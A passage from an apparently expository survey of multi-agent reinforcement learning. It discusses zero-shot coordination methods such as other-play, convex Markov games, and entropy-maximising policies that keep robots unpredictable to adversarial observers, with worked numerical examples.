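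Self-play, in which one algorithm trains both players together, doesn't find this solution, because two players who can agree in advance earn more with any of the other nine levers. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

Other-play maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

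where $J$ is the expected return of the pair and $\phi$ is a random relabelling of states and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In practice, the algorithm gives each agent its own random labels at the start of every episode. A habit such as "lever 4" then stops working, because lever 4 is a different lever for the partner.

Other-play can't help the two cars. Left and right are interchangeable in their game, so the policy "always keep right" is paired with "always keep left" half the time and earns 0.5 on average, no better than choosing a side at random. The cars need a convention from outside the game, such as a highway code.

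A harder test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a perfect score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must share information through hints. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that the game's symmetries are the 120 ways of swapping its five colours. Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

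Most tasks' symmetries aren't given in advance, and finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns transformations that roughly preserve the score, including some that are more than relabellings. Agents trained with 11 of these transformations averaged 23.59 points in Hanabi when their partners were transformed copies of themselves. Cui and colleagues don't use symmetries. They train agents at a series of levels simultaneously, each learning to play well with the agent one level below, and report competitive results in Hanabi, including with a bot that imitates people.

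### Varied training, recognisable behaviour

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with a population of self-play agents, including less skilled copies saved earlier in training. This agent scored significantly higher with new partners, both human and artificial, than agents trained through self-play and agents trained with an imitation of human players.

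Later methods deliberately make the population more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one method that adds the population's entropy to the training objective, and proposes another that learns a generative model of partners and trains against it.

To learn to adapt, an agent needs training partners that differ from one another but each behave consistently. Suppose a car trains with a population in which half the cars always keep right and half always keep left. If it can watch the other car's first movements, it can learn to choose the matching side and pass every time. If every other car instead picks a side at random at the last moment, the learning car has nothing to learn and earns 0.5 on average whatever it does.

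Training of this kind produces an agent that adapts, but two adaptive agents can get in each other's way, like people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If one of them always kept right, the other could adapt and they would pass every time. So a designer may want an agent that trains with all kinds of partners but shows one recognisable habit in use, and drops that habit when its partner clearly has a different one.

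Some teams must explore together before they can form useful habits. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) made the rover task from the E2C experiments harder by using a single distant point that counted only if the whole team of three to six rovers was there. Rovers that earned a bonus for the variety of their own observations failed because they clustered in the same regions without reaching the point together.

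Rewarding the entropy of the team's joint observations is difficult, because the number of combinations explodes and their distribution shifts as all the rovers learn. Aydeniz and colleagues instead estimate what each rover's latest move contributed:

$$\log p(o^i_t\mid o^{-i}_t)-\log p(o^i_{t-1}\mid o^{-i}_t).$$

This compares the rover's new observation with its previous one, given what its teammates ($-i$) see now. Over ten seeds, teams trained with the new reward learned to reach the point and earned high rewards.

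However, the published algorithm reverses the sign of this difference before turning it into a reward. The reward is 1.48 if two past observations lie close to the new one and eight lie close to the previous one, but 0.26 if those counts are swapped. The rovers therefore earned more for unusual observations, whereas the formula favours observations that fit their teammates' behaviour. The experiment is better evidence for a new kind of novelty bonus than for rewarding coordination directly.

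### Stable habits can be good or bad

In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) study groups of agents whose objectives can include entropy, distance from a reference policy or any other concave function of their own occupancy measures. They prove that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent follows a single, possibly stochastic policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, so exploitability, the most that any agent could gain this way, is zero.

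Agents with zero exploitability can still coordinate poorly. In one test game, three players decide every night whether to go to a bar. Going earns 2 if at most two players go and 0 if all three do. Staying home earns 1.

| Equilibrium | Average payoffs per night |
|---|---|
| Each player goes with probability 0.707 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One player always goes, the other two take turns | 2, 1.5, 1.5 |

In the random equilibrium, the bar is overcrowded on 35% of nights, and nobody does better than they would by staying at home. Everybody is better off in the predictable equilibrium, though some gain more than others. Gemp and colleagues' algorithm found the random equilibrium, while a simpler method in which the players update their policies one after another found the predictable one.

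Predictable arrangements can also be fair. In another game, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose the same one, each earns 3 for their favourite or 2 for the other, and if they choose differently, they earn nothing. Gemp and colleagues added a penalty for attending one concert together more often than the other. In all ten runs, both players learned to pick their favourite 60% of the time. This is fair, but they end up at different concerts 52% of the time and earn an average of only 1.2 per day. If they alternated together between Bach and Stravinsky, they would average 2.5, and the outcome would be just as fair.

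An entropy bonus can still help agents find a better equilibrium during training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Gemp and colleagues used an entropy bonus to make the players visit every combination of choices, including mutual cooperation, then reduced it to zero. The final policies earned 0.47 per player, compared with 0.33 for permanent defection, but remained fairly random. After a round of mutual cooperation, each player cooperated again with probability 0.73, so both cooperated only 53% of the time.

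They also started from human play and penalized the policy for departing from people's occupancy measure, reducing the penalty during training. The resulting policy cooperated after mutual cooperation 83% of the time, close to the human rate of 86%, but its exploitability was 0.00014 instead of 0.47.

In this framework, an agent's objective can't include the other agents' occupancy measures. Barakat and colleagues extend the framework to allow objectives that do. A designer would need such an objective, for example, to reward two robots for covering different rooms.

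### A fixed habit against an opponent

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 from the agent if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent chooses heads with probability $p$, an opponent who knows $p$ can win $|2p-1|$ per round on average. This is 0 if the agent flips a fair coin and 1 if it always chooses heads. A norm floor of 0.6 would force the agent to make one choice at least 72% of the time, so it would lose at least 0.45 per round on average to this opponent. The same kind of constraint helped users of the wireless network avoid each other, but it hurts the agent here.

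An agent needs a high entropy rate to protect itself against an opponent who can learn its patterns. An entropy floor on the action marginal isn't enough, because an agent that alternates between heads and tails meets any such floor, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) studies two opponents whose objectives can include functions such as entropy. The solution is a pair of policies where neither opponent can do better by changing only its own.

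### Reaching a goal while an observer guesses

A robot in hostile surroundings usually has to complete a task while avoiding an opponent. Savas and colleagues maximise the total entropy of the robot's path, subject to a minimum probability of completing the task. They must also limit the expected time, because a robot that is free to wander can often raise its entropy without bound. The resulting problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best policy if the transition probabilities are known.

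Their observer knows the policy and asks yes-or-no questions about the robot's next square, starting with the likeliest. If the possible squares have probabilities $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots\ge p_n$, the expected number of questions is

$$p_1+2p_2+\dots+(n-1)\,p_{n-1}+(n-1)\,p_n.$$

The last square needs no question of its own because it is the only one left. Finding the right square takes 2.25 questions on average when all four are equally likely, and 1.5 when one has a 70% chance and the other three have 10% each.

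In one grid world, the robot needed at least 14 steps on average to reach its target. When limited to 14 steps, it used only the shortest routes, but a limit of 60 let it spread its visits over much more of the grid. In another grid world, Savas and colleagues set a limit of 33 steps and added up to four places the robot had to visit on the way. Each addition made the robot easier to predict, and the number of questions dropped sharply once there were three, because the robot had little time left for detours.

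They also tested a randomly generated environment in which no policy could succeed more than 75% of the time. The robot became harder to predict as they lowered the required success rate. At 50%, the observer needed twice as many questions as it did with an older method for randomising the robot's actions.

When several routes are equally good, an agent can be unpredictable without being slower. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) placed a robot in a four-room building where the shortest routes to the target led through either of two rooms. The entropy-maximising robot used each room half the time and arrived just as fast as a robot that always used the same one. They also prove that a robot with limited sensors can never achieve higher entropy than one that sees everything, since the better-informed robot could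 always imitate it.

Total entropy is the wrong measure for a robot that repeats its task forever. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) describes a robot that must return to certain squares repeatedly. When total entropy was maximised, the robot eventually settled into a fixed routine, and an observer needed no questions to identify its next square. Maximising the entropy rate instead raised this to 2.56 questions per step, compared with 2.8 for a uniform choice among five squares.

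In a second task, the robot collected data at one station and had to upload it at another within a time limit. The table gives the highest achievable entropy rate in one region of the grid.

| Time limit (steps) | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| None | 1.18 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few steps of slack. With a limit of one step, the robot has no choice about where to go, so no training method can hide its movements.

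A lower-entropy policy can be a better defence when an opponent values some places more than others. Suppose a guard robot can watch either a vault holding 3 units of value or an office holding 1, and a burglar who knows its policy robs whichever offers the higher expected gain.

| Guard's policy | Entropy | Burglar's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 1.5 |
| Always the vault | 0 | 1 |
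| Vault with probability 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.75 |

The policy with the highest entropy is the worst of the three. Maximising entropy is reasonable when the designer doesn't know the opponent's goal, but minimising the opponent's gain directly is better if the goal is known.

### Partners and opponents watching the same agent

Agents often have partners and opponents at the same time. ELIGN rewards agents for being predictable to teammates, and for opponents it reverses the sign of the reward, so that agents earn more when their observations differ from what an adversary would predict. In the game keep-away, two agents know which landmark is the goal, while two adversaries have to infer it and push the agents away. Agents with the reversed reward scored 19.5 ± 5.1, compared with 4.6 ± 3.3 for the task reward alone and 3.0 ± 4.0 for agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates. But in a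 second game, where an adversary also had to infer the goal, agents rewarded for being predictable to teammates scored best, with 102 ± 6 compared with 92 ± 4 for the reversed reward. Ma and colleagues tested the two rewards separately, so the experiments don't show whether one agent can learn to be predictable to teammates and unpredictable to opponents.

In principle, agents can be predictable to their partners and unpredictable to an opponent if the partners share a secret. Suppose two cars that meet on a narrow road are carrying valuables, and an ambusher wins by guessing which side they will use. Before setting out, the cars store the same list of random coin tosses, and they use one toss at each encounter to choose a side.

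| Policy | Cars pass | Ambusher guesses a car's side |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep right | 100% | 100% |
| Separate coin tosses | 50% | 50% |
| Shared secret list | 100% | 50% |

The entropy of a car's choice is 0.693 for the ambusher but zero for the other car, which knows the list. Neither a norm floor nor an ordinary entropy-rate penalty would allow this solution, because both treat the car's choices as random. A suitable constraint would cap the entropy given what the partner knows and set a lower limit on the entropy given what the opponent knows.

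The list has to be long enough to keep the cars unpredictable to an ambusher. If the cars reuse a list of ten tosses, an ambusher who records ten encounters can predict all the later ones. If one car loses its place in the list, the two are back to passing half the time.

Cars can also signal their choice just before they meet, for instance by encrypted radio. An indicator light would work only if the ambusher couldn't see it or had no time to react. The cars need a fallback in case the signal fails, but if the fallback is "keep right", an ambusher can make them predictable by jamming the radio.

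Sometimes agents need no secret because their partner and opponent want to know different things. In the second ELIGN game, the adversary can find the goal only by watching where the agents go, so the agents should cover all the landmarks. They can still be easy for each other to anticipate, for example if each always goes to its own landmark. Likewise, a delivery robot can always pass oncoming robots on the right while varying its route to hide its destination.
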